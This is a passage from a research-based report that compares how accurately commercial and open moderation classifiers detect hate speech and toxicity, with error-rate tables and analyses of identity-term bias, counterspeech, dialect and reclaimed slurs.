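The audit's error rates also show how the services would compare on a site where few comments are toxic. Suppose a news site receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 (5%) are toxic and 9,500 are acceptable. At its error rates on Civil Comments, Perspective would miss 20.9% of the toxic comments and catch about 396. It would also flag 3.3% of the acceptable comments, or about 314. The same calculation for Amazon and Google gives the following results.

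| Service | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed | Acceptable comments flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 396 | 104 | 314 | 56% |
| Amazon | 460 | 40 | 713 | 39% |
| Google Cloud | 491 | 9 | 5,548 | 8% |

Google's service catches almost every toxic comment here, but it flags about 6,000 of the 10,000 comments, and more than nine in ten of those flags are wrong. Moderators would have to read all the flagged comments. If the site deleted them automatically, it would remove more than half of all comments.

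The example also reverses the order of the top two services. Amazon was more accurate than Perspective on the balanced set (92.2% to 87.8%), but on this site it makes 753 mistakes and Perspective only 418. Most comments here are acceptable, so the false positive rate matters more than the miss rate. With these error rates, Amazon makes fewer mistakes only if more than about a quarter of the comments are toxic. A site that considers a missed threat much worse than a wrongly flagged joke might still prefer Amazon.

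Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 95% of these comments correctly, compared with 92.5% for Amazon. The example is also optimistic, because its error rates come from comments on which all the raters agreed, and a real site receives many borderline ones.

### Tests on ordinary posts

Researchers can test how classifiers do on what people actually post by labelling every post in a random sample. This is expensive because nearly everything in the sample is harmless. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all, from the roughly 375 million posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided.

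Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective's identity attack score, its closest equivalent to a hate speech score, with open-source hate speech models and two small language models from 2024. They ran all of them on the tweets, of which only 0.7% were hateful on average, and also on existing academic test sets and HateCheck, the set of sentences written to expose classifiers' weaknesses. The table gives the average precision for English, where 1 is perfect.

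| Classifier | Academic test sets | HateCheck | Ordinary English tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.589 | 0.951 | 0.101 |
| Best open-source hate speech model | 0.382 | 0.822 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.388 | 0.885 | 0.046 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.361 | 0.874 | 0.035 |

Part of the fall occurs because average precision drops as hate becomes rarer, even if the classifier ranks texts just as well as before. Only about 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, so random guessing would score about 0.004, and Perspective scored roughly 25 times that. Even so, a customer who acted on its highest scores would have been wrong most of the time. The English tweets included only about 80 hateful ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

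Perspective did badly, but usually better than the alternatives. It beat the best open-source model in every language except German, where the two were almost equal, though it clearly lost on Nigerian tweets. Earlier studies on academic test sets had often found academic models better. Tonneau and colleagues think the results differ because Jigsaw built Perspective to work on unfamiliar text, while academic models tend to be fitted to one dataset. All the classifiers did worse in non-European languages. The two language models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores don't show how well a large model would do now.

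The most common confusion was between hate and other offensive language. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets from each language or country, about a third were offensive but not hateful, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." Others quoted hateful remarks to report or question them, and some were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the earlier tweet. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, so mistaking even a small share of them for hate produces many wrong flags.

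These results make automatic removal hard to defend, but a classifier can still reduce the work of human moderators. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much hate moderators would find if they reviewed only the highest-scoring tweets. They used the best classifier for each language or country, which was usually Perspective. In most cases, reviewing the top 1% of all tweets would uncover 20% to 40% of the hate. To find more than 80%, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English alone. Platforms may do better because they also have user reports, account histories and their own private models.

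A 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin, cited in a 2026 paper by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with people's judgments of whether the tweets were uncivil. Perspective's best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33.

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either number is low. In the example of the news site, Perspective has a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.79, so its F1 is about 0.65. Google's recall is 0.98, but its precision is only 0.08, so its F1 is 0.15. A classifier with an F1 of 0.33 could catch a third of the uncivil tweets and be right in a third of its flags, or it could catch all of them and be wrong in four out of five flags.

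*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) used an AI classifier on 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure something other than toxicity. The trend may still be real, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes at the same rate every year can detect a rise even if many individual scores are wrong. But if politicians started writing more often about subjects that Perspective tends to flag, the scores would rise without an equal rise in incivility. Researchers would need hand-labelled tweets from several years to tell which happened.

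*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of civility in American news and found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility there.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied posts about gaming in general and about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. The team labelled 2,053 Reddit posts by hand and ran Perspective and OpenAI's current model on them. Perspective classified about 93% of the posts correctly and OpenAI about 95%, but their F1 scores were only 0.30 and 0.09. The team estimated that fewer than 4% of posts in these Reddit communities were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of about 96%.

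OpenAI's endpoint has no toxicity category, and a post can be toxic by the team's rules without breaking any of OpenAI's policies, which may explain part of the endpoint's very low score. On the same Reddit posts, a detector that Zhang and colleagues built from a large language model reached an F1 of 0.78. It had an advantage over the general services because they designed it for these communities and their own definition of toxicity. Still, the result shows that software can find much more of the toxicity in these posts than either service did.

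### When people disagree about the label

All of these tests treat the human label as correct. To see why the services failed, two members of the 2025 audit team reread about 2,000 of the apparent errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain, and they often disagreed with the labels. They judged 13% of Perspective's apparent false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful. They judged 7% to 12% of the apparent misses not hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about many others. Some errors in the table above are therefore labeling errors, and small differences between services may not be real.

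Researchers can avoid many of these disputes by keeping only texts the raters agree on, as Hartmann and colleagues did, but that also removes the hardest cases. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), a test of the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch, used texts from SBIC and varied how many raters had to find a text offensive before it counted as hateful. The filter caught a smaller share of the hate when the test included less clear-cut texts. Tonneau and colleagues also found that classifiers were more likely to miss hateful tweets that had divided the raters. Tests with unanimous labels therefore probably underestimate how much hate a service misses on a real site.

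High agreement figures can hide these disputes. In *HateDay*, all three raters agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but the remaining 6.6% is more than nine times the share of tweets that were hateful. Although many of the disagreements may have been about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, the overall figure is a poor measure of how well the raters agreed on hate.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of hate speech, so better rating cannot resolve them. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate speech, including statements like "Greens are vermin." Such attacks made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample. OpenAI's hate category covers race, religion, gender and similar characteristics, so a classifier that followed OpenAI's rules perfectly would miss much of what these raters called hate.

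Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of how well classifiers detect hate written by language models, and added Perspective and omni-moderation, in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They found omni-moderation slightly more robust than OpenAI's older model against hateful text altered to avoid detection. They could not label their 16,524 new texts by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which costs less than human raters but adds another source of error.

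When Becker and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini against the human labels from the original study, it disagreed with 13.6% of them. It labeled as hateful 748 texts that people had considered acceptable, and made the reverse mistake 270 times. A classifier that flags too much will therefore look more accurate when scored against GPT-5-mini's labels than against human ones. Omni-moderation is also built on an OpenAI language model, so it may share some of GPT-5-mini's mistakes, and the test would then count those mistakes as correct.

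## Experiments that change one part of a sentence

The audits in the previous section depended on human labels, which people often disagreed about. Researchers can avoid some of that disagreement by changing one part of a sentence and keeping the rest fixed. If "My neighbours are gay" scores 0.4 and "My neighbours are straight" scores 0.1, the word "gay" must have caused the difference. People only need to agree that both sentences deserve the same score, not on how hateful either one is.

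Dixon and colleagues used templates this way in 2017, on a classifier that was not the live service. Outsiders have since run similar experiments on live services and changed other things besides the group, for example by adding a "not" or quoting an insult to condemn it.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English sentences divided into 29 tests that each isolate one ability. To choose the tests, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

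Eighteen of HateCheck's tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain non-hateful sentences that closely resemble them. For example, "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants". Five people checked each sentence, and the team kept a sentence only if at least four of them agreed with its intended label. The labels are therefore much less disputed than those in most collections of real posts. The drawback is that HateCheck leaves out difficult material such as humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the reader's values.

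Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020 and counted any identity attack score above 0.5 as a flag. The table shows about half of the tests.

| What the test isolates | Example | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | "I am going to shoot the next [group] I see." | Hateful | 100% |
| Dehumanization | "[Group] are scum." | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Negated positive statement | "[Group] lives do not matter." | Hateful | 96.4% |
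| Implicit hate | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Letters replaced by digits | "[Group] lives aren't worth sh1t." | Hateful | 68.2% |
| Hateful slur | "You are just a [slur] to me." | Hateful | 66.0% |
| Swearing without hate | A complaint about a bad day | Not hateful | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | "I love [group]." | Not hateful | 54.0% |
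| Reclaimed slur | A group member's friendly use of a slur | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 3.8% |

Overall, Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the others. It reliably distinguished hateful from non-hateful swearing. It did worst on negated hate, classifying only 5 of 133 sentences correctly, so the high score for "[Group] lives do not matter" is weak evidence that it could process negation. It more likely reacted to a group's name near a hostile phrase, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changed the meaning.

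A classifier can do well on one test and still be poor at detecting hate. Röttger and colleagues also tested SiftNinja, a moderation service from the company Two Hat, which classified 96.2% of the negated sentences correctly because it flagged almost nothing. It missed 91% of the hateful sentences. The team warns that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness, so HateCheck should supplement, not replace, tests on real posts.

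### What later tests with these sentences found

The 2020 results describe Perspective as it was almost six years ago. Its later average precision of 0.951 on HateCheck, from the *HateDay* study, can be consistent with 3.8% on negated hate. The negated sentences make up less than 4% of HateCheck, so a classifier can get all of them wrong without lowering its score much. Random guessing would already score about 0.69, because about 69% of the sentences are hateful.

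In 2020, Perspective's accuracy was similar for all seven of HateCheck's groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%, but later work found that its scores differed by group. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) filled each of 333 HateCheck templates with all seven groups and measured how far each version's score was from the middle score for its template. Perspective gave higher scores when a sentence named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it named women or disabled people. Scores from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that anyone can download, differed in the same directions.

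Both findings can be true, because an openly hateful sentence can lose a tenth of a point and still score far above the threshold. Jigsaw may also have changed the model between the two tests.

The bias matters more when the wording is less blunt. HateCheck's sentences average just under nine words, and most come from templates, so they don't sound much like real posts. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) replaces them with more varied sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Jin and colleagues found that Perspective caught 97% of the hateful sentences about Black people in that set and 95% of those about gay people and about Muslims, but only 62% of those about women, 58% about immigrants and 55% about disabled people.

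Some of this gap could come from differences between the sentences, since GPT-3.5 wrote a separate set for each group. To check how much the group's name mattered, Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average bias from the scores for that group's sentences. The share of hateful sentences caught rose to 78% for women and 75% for disabled people, with few additional sentences wrongly flagged, while the share for Black people fell to 84%. The names therefore explain a good part of the gap. A customer could make the same correction only if it knew which group each comment was about.

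Language models seem to have made more progress on negation than on quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) breaks down results by test for three open models. Llama 3 misclassified 37% of the negated sentences and Flan-T5 misclassified 22%, compared with 96% for Perspective in 2020. But on sentences that quote hate to condemn it, the error rates were 94% for Llama 3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for a Mistral model. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

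*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) relies on OpenAI's endpoint partly because the endpoint scored highest on HateModerate, a collection drawn from several earlier datasets. One of those datasets is HateCheck, which OpenAI had used in training, so the endpoint may have had an advantage.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), which Jigsaw commissioned, extended the tests to ten more languages. Perspective offered its identity attack score in only three of them: German, Italian and Portuguese. A research model did better than Perspective in all three, although the team had not trained it on any German hate speech.

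### Swapping one group for another

In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues measured the effect of a group's name with the counterfactual token fairness score, which is a sentence's score with a majority-group word minus its score with a minority-group word. For example, if "Being straight is great" scored 0.10 and "Being gay is great" scored 0.35 (invented numbers), the result would be 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25. A negative result means the sentence scored as more hateful with the minority-group word, and zero means the swap made no difference.

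The team used 34 word pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "Jewish" and "Christian". Twelve of the pairs concern LGBTQIA+ people, but only one concerns Black people and only one concerns Asian people. They put the words into templates by Dixon and colleagues, which gave 25,738 sentence pairs, and into texts from HateXplain, which gave another 9,190.

The mean for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. An effect of that size can easily change a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmless sentence that scores 0.30 with "straight" would pass, but the same sentence with "gay" would score 0.54 and be flagged. LGBTQIA+ words had the strongest negative effect overall, and the effect appeared in every service and both sets of sentences.

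OpenAI's service, which was still running its older model, was the least biased across groups and datasets. OpenAI had trained the model on sentences that paired identity terms with harmless objects, which may have helped. Amazon's service showed a strong bias against Muslim and Jewish words, but the bias disappeared in sentences that were already hateful. Most services showed smaller effects in hateful sentences because scores can't go above 1, so a sentence that already scores 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05.

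The choice of comparison word also affects the result. In an example from the audit, with scores averaged over all the services, "Being Black is fun" scores 0.31, "Being White is fun" 0.33 and "Being Female is fun" 0.16. Comparing the first two sentences suggests no bias against Black people, but both score about twice as high as the third. A service that gives high scores to any mention of race would look fair when Black is compared only with White, even while it flagged harmless comments about race.

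This may explain why the swaps did not reveal the large bias that Hartmann and colleagues expected after Google's service wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" caused the flags, but their list of swaps includes "Islam" and "Christianity". If Google's topic category for religion and belief counted towards the score, as seems plausible from the earlier comparison, "Christian" would raise the score about as much as "Muslim", so swapping them would barely change it.

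Swaps can also change what a sentence means. One HateXplain text claims that Jews run the government, an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. Replacing "Jews" with "Christians" turns it into a more ordinary complaint about religion in politics. A good classifier should score the second version lower, but the difference would count as bias in the test. The problem affects much of the HateXplain sample, since 85% of its sentences are labeled hateful, including 97% of those about Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues therefore calculated results for hateful and non-hateful sentences separately. The non-hateful templates give the clearest evidence, but they least resemble real posts.

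### Which words cause the mistakes

A swap test covers only the words that researchers thought of in advance. To look for others, Hartmann and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here it divides a text's score among its words. Software hides some of the words, gets a new score from the service, and repeats this with other combinations. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word becomes visible.

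In another example with invented scores, the text "gay wedding" scores 0.05 with both words hidden, 0.45 with only "gay" visible, 0.03 with only "wedding" visible, and 0.35 with both visible. Revealing "gay" adds 0.40 when "wedding" is hidden and 0.32 when "wedding" is visible, so the Shapley value of "gay" is the average, 0.36. The same steps give "wedding" a value of −0.06. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores with both words visible and both hidden.

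The number of scores required doubles with each added word, from four for two words to more than a million for twenty, so the software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. The analysis still took more than a million queries, even though the team limited it to texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had misclassified. Perspective and Microsoft's service each took two weeks of continuous requests.

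Names of groups were among the main causes of false positives at all five services. For Google's service, 26 of the 50 most influential words were group names. When a service missed hateful text, positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had often lowered the score. Shapley values show which words moved a score, but not why the model learned to react to those words. They are also calculated from the service's scores for texts with missing words, which no real user would write.

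The two team members who reread a random 5% of the errors (928 false positives and 1,086 misses) also assigned each error a likely cause. The table gives some of the causes as a share of each service's false positives.

| Likely cause of the false positive | Amazon | Google Cloud | Microsoft | OpenAI (older model) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
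| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur used without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Negation | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |

Neutral mentions account for 6% of Perspective's mistakes, a good sign for Jigsaw, which had worked on that fault since 2017. But the figures are shares of each service's mistakes, not error rates, so a service can have a low share for one cause because it makes many mistakes of other kinds.

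HateCheck measures how often a classifier fails when someone negates a hateful phrase, while the hand-coding measures what share of all the classifier's errors involve negation. The small shares for negation don't contradict HateCheck, because a classifier can fail nearly every time on something that people rarely write. Site operators need both numbers to work out how much harm a weakness does.

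Implicit hate was the most common cause of misses for every service, at 19% to 28%. Another 8% to 15% of the missed texts used an unfamiliar or indirect name for the targeted group. Amazon's service had the most trouble with these names, and some of those it failed to recognize were slurs. This fits the results for false positives, since a classifier that relies on familiar group names will have less information to use when they are missing.

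The hand-coding does not independently confirm the Shapley analysis, because the two coders looked at the Shapley values when deciding on a cause. They also often disagreed. When they coded the same texts separately, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after excluding texts that either had marked as unsure.

### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a much larger experiment that included omni-moderation, OpenAI's current moderation model. Each sentence combines "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, such as "All [group] are a plague on society." Most sentences also end with a call to act, ranging from a vague appeal up to a demand for extermination.

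The experiment used every combination of 2 quantifiers, 125 groups, 54 phrases and 71 endings, one of them blank. That makes 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 for each group. The paper reports 55 phrases, but only 54 fits its totals. The set also contains about 380,000 positive and neutral sentences. The groups include religions, races and sexual orientations, but also Boomers, Ivy League students and anti-vaxxers, and some are referred to by slurs.

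Besides OpenAI's endpoint, Fasching and Lelkes tested Mistral's moderation endpoint, Perspective and four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. They asked the language models to rate each sentence for hate speech. Each model's ratings barely changed when they tried ten different prompts, so the choice of prompt probably doesn't explain the disagreements between models.

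Average scores for the same hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied less for groups defined by sexual orientation, race or gender than for those defined by education, class or special interests such as animal rights. They varied least for some of the worst slurs. Sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur, for example, averaged at least 0.81 in every system.

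| Target of the hateful sentences | Mistral endpoint | OpenAI endpoint | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Christians" | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.588 |
| "Woke people" | 0.943 | 0.417 | 0.508 |

These gaps overstate how often the services would make different decisions, because their scores run on different scales. Fasching and Lelkes worked out that Mistral's endpoint flagged texts scoring above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 would lead to a flag only from OpenAI. The study used Perspective's toxicity score as a hate score.

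OpenAI's scores also varied much more than Mistral's. The middle half of OpenAI's scores spanned 0.747, compared with only 0.014 for Mistral's. Fasching and Lelkes describe OpenAI's wider range as less consistent, but the sentences vary widely too. The hateful set includes both "All rich people are too sensitive" and calls to exterminate Jews. A service that gives nearly every sentence the same high score is consistent but gives a moderator little help in deciding which to read first.

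The results for positive sentences suggest that Mistral's scores depend mainly on the group's name, and OpenAI's on what the sentence says about the group. Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 to praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.02 and 0.03. OpenAI's endpoint also gave low scores, between 0.018 and 0.142, to sentences that praised people while calling them by a racial slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave those sentences at least 0.855.

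None of this shows which system is right. Fasching and Lelkes cite Mistral's scores for praise of the Klan when discussing false positives, but many websites would want to remove such praise. They treat praise that contains a slur as implicit hate, although some members of the group the slur targets might use the same words in a friendly way. Their design also counts "All Nazis are evil" as hate speech. A low hate score for an attack on "woke people" could be correct under OpenAI's definition of hate.

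The design produces some sentences that hardly anyone would post, such as "All blind people are taking jobs from us." These are acceptable for testing whether a group's name changes a score, but the averages can't predict how often the services would disagree on a real site. The researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgments of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

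## Tests with dialects, reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and other languages

The swap tests used pairs of sentences that should get the same score, but the same sentence can deserve different scores depending on who wrote it, to whom and in reply to what. A slur can be a greeting between friends in the group it targets, but abuse from a stranger. A moderation API usually receives only the text, with no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation.

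Röttger and colleagues found with HateCheck that Perspective did badly on reclaimed slurs and on hate speech quoted in order to condemn it, but they used short sentences they had written for the test. Other researchers have used real posts, and some have asked members of the targeted groups to judge them. Their results also help to test the defence that no classifier can know who is speaking.

### Dialect and friendly insults

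In African-American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and isn't rude. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06.

In December 2018, the team also ran Perspective on several collections of tweets. For two collections that other researchers had built to study abuse, the team compared Perspective's toxicity scores with a program's estimate of how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In random tweets from two more general collections, the correlations with dialect and with users' self-reported race were only 0.06 and 0.04. The overall bias on ordinary tweets was therefore slight, but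 errors could still be large on the few tweets that contain a word like "ass" or a reclaimed slur.

The best-known figures from the same paper are for classifiers the team trained, not for Perspective. One classifier labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. It was trained on labels from raters who more often called tweets in the dialect offensive. Perspective's raters also judged comments without knowing who wrote them, so its training labels could have been skewed in the same way.

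Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied drag queens' tweets in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*. They draw on linguists' work on "mock impoliteness", the teasing insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility from outside. A program that scores only the words can't distinguish this teasing from a real attack. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite the study as evidence that Perspective over-moderates reclaimed slurs.

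### Posts that repeat hate to reject it

Someone who replies by calling "Jews are born greedy" a medieval stereotype is repeating a hateful claim in order to reject it. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as opposed to using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Perspective and several language models could tell the two apart, using hateful statements and replies by human experts from two public collections. The table shows how often each system made a mistake.

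| Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 90 texts of each kind, and most have a margin of error of 5 to 10 points. Even so, GPT-4 flagged less counterspeech and missed fewer hateful statements than Perspective's identity attack and toxicity scores, so a different threshold alone probably can't explain its advantage over those two. Perspective's insult score flagged less counterspeech than GPT-4 but missed about three times as many hateful statements.

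Perspective did much better here than on HateCheck, where it misclassified 84% of the sentences that quote hate. This is probably because HateCheck's sentences repeat an entire hateful statement, while real counterspeech borrows only a few words. In this study, the longest phrase a reply shared with the statement it answered averaged 3.4 words, counting replies to misinformation as well as hate. The language models made fewer mistakes when Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between use and mention in the prompt. Customers can't do this with Perspective, which doesn't accept instructions.

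Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) found in *How toxic is antisemitism?* that Perspective scored posts criticizing antisemitism higher than posts endorsing it on four of the five attributes tested, all except threat. They ran it on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, about 19% of which expressed or discussed antisemitism. Openly antisemitic posts had a median identity attack score of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for coded ones, which might blame the pandemic on a "financial elite" without mentioning Jews.

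Nearly all the antisemitism-related posts from Telegram endorsed antisemitism, while most of those from Twitter criticized it. Mihaljević and Steffen had picked the tweets by searching for keywords related to antisemitism, so the critics may have scored higher because they used words like "Jews" and "Nazis" more often. To check, they compared individual sentences on the same subject. In one pair, the critical sentence scored above 0.9 for identity attack, while the antisemitic one scored below about 0.2 on every attribute. A German site that used Perspective with a strict threshold could remove posts that object to coded antisemitism and leave the antisemitic posts up.

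### Reclaimed slurs

Two studies from 2026 used the same 300 texts to examine reclaimed slurs. For the first, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues chose 100 texts each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, a slur for gay men). About half came directly from Twitter and the rest from existing research collections. The team picked texts that an open-source classifier had rated either very high or very low for identity attacks, so they are not a sample of ordinary posts.

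The team recruited 21 annotators from the targeted communities through organizations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Nine judged the b-word texts, and six judged each of the other two sets. For each text, they decided whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all annotators agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It also gives the average gap between Perspective's identity attack score and the share of annotators who wanted the text reported.

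| Slur | Agreement, author in the group | Agreement, author outside it | Perspective's gap, author in the group | Perspective's gap, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores are not calibrated, so the size of each gap means little, but the difference between the last two columns is informative. For texts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what annotators wanted when the author was not Black, but far from it when the author was Black. Perspective gave all of these texts at least 0.40. For texts containing the f-word, the author's identity made almost no difference to how closely the scores matched what annotators wanted.

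Some of the largest errors had nothing to do with identity. Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also a slur. It also gave a high score to a post that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

### An audit of nine systems

For the second study, in *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on these 300 texts. Four were built for moderation: omni-moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Four were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small model that the paper calls WildChat. The ninth was Perspective. The general models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than the best now available.

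Chance and Chang tested whether the moderation systems could tell if the slur in each text was reclaimed or derogatory. At least five community members had labelled each text, and the label most of them chose counted as correct. Several of the systems can't make this distinction directly, so the researchers converted their outputs. For example, they counted a text as derogatory if Llama Guard classified it as unsafe or if Perspective's identity attack score exceeded 0.7.

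They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators label 59 of 100 texts as reclaimed, and a system labels 50 of the same 100 as reclaimed. If the system chose those 50 at random, it would agree with the annotators on about 50 texts (0.59 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.50). If they actually agree on 61, kappa is (0.61 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

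Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was best for the b-word and worst for the n-word. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04, from Llama 3.1. About 59% of the 300 texts were reclaimed, and most of the systems were right less often than a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been. WildGuard, designed to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed text as harmful.

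Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities. The kappa values are weak evidence for this, because the annotators did not agree about the n-word. Their alpha on whether it was reclaimed was −0.025. For each of the three slurs, all annotators gave the same answer on only 11% to 13% of the texts. Even a good system can't reliably match labels that depend so much on which six people took part. The flags and scores are better evidence. Llama Guard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, and Perspective never gave the n-word a low score.

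The paper also includes labels and written reasons from omni-moderation, and describes how its outputs changed with a different prompt. OpenAI's endpoint returns only flags and scores and takes no instructions, so these results can't describe the endpoint that customers use. The kappa range above includes one of these results. The only remaining result is a comparison of the endpoint's hate and harassment scores with the share of annotators who called each text derogatory.

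Many reclaimed texts had scores above the share of annotators who called them derogatory, which Chance and Chang treat as a sign of over-moderation. But by this measure, any score above zero is too high for a text that no annotator called derogatory, even a score that would never lead to a flag. The b-word results are more worrying because many of the derogatory texts had hate scores near zero and low harassment scores. A low hate score can be right when the insult is aimed at one person, but such an insult should normally count as harassment, so omni-moderation probably missed some abuse.

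### What happened when the prompt included definitions

Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, and GPT-4o rose above the 59% that giving the same answer every time would achieve. Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse, because most of the answers they changed had been right. The models that wrote out their reasons tended to repeat the wording of the definitions, whichever answer they gave.

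ShieldGemma works from a written policy, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate it. The model's F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the probability of a violation also fell for derogatory texts, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the two decreases were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. ShieldGemma had become more lenient overall and only slightly better at distinguishing the two uses. A customer could get much of the same benefit by raising the threshold for flagging text.

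### German, Hindi and other languages

Perspective gave German text higher toxicity scores than the same text in English. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) first saw a difference in a random sample of European tweets, where the median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To check whether German speakers were simply ruder, the team used software to translate German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions in late 2023. The median was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations.

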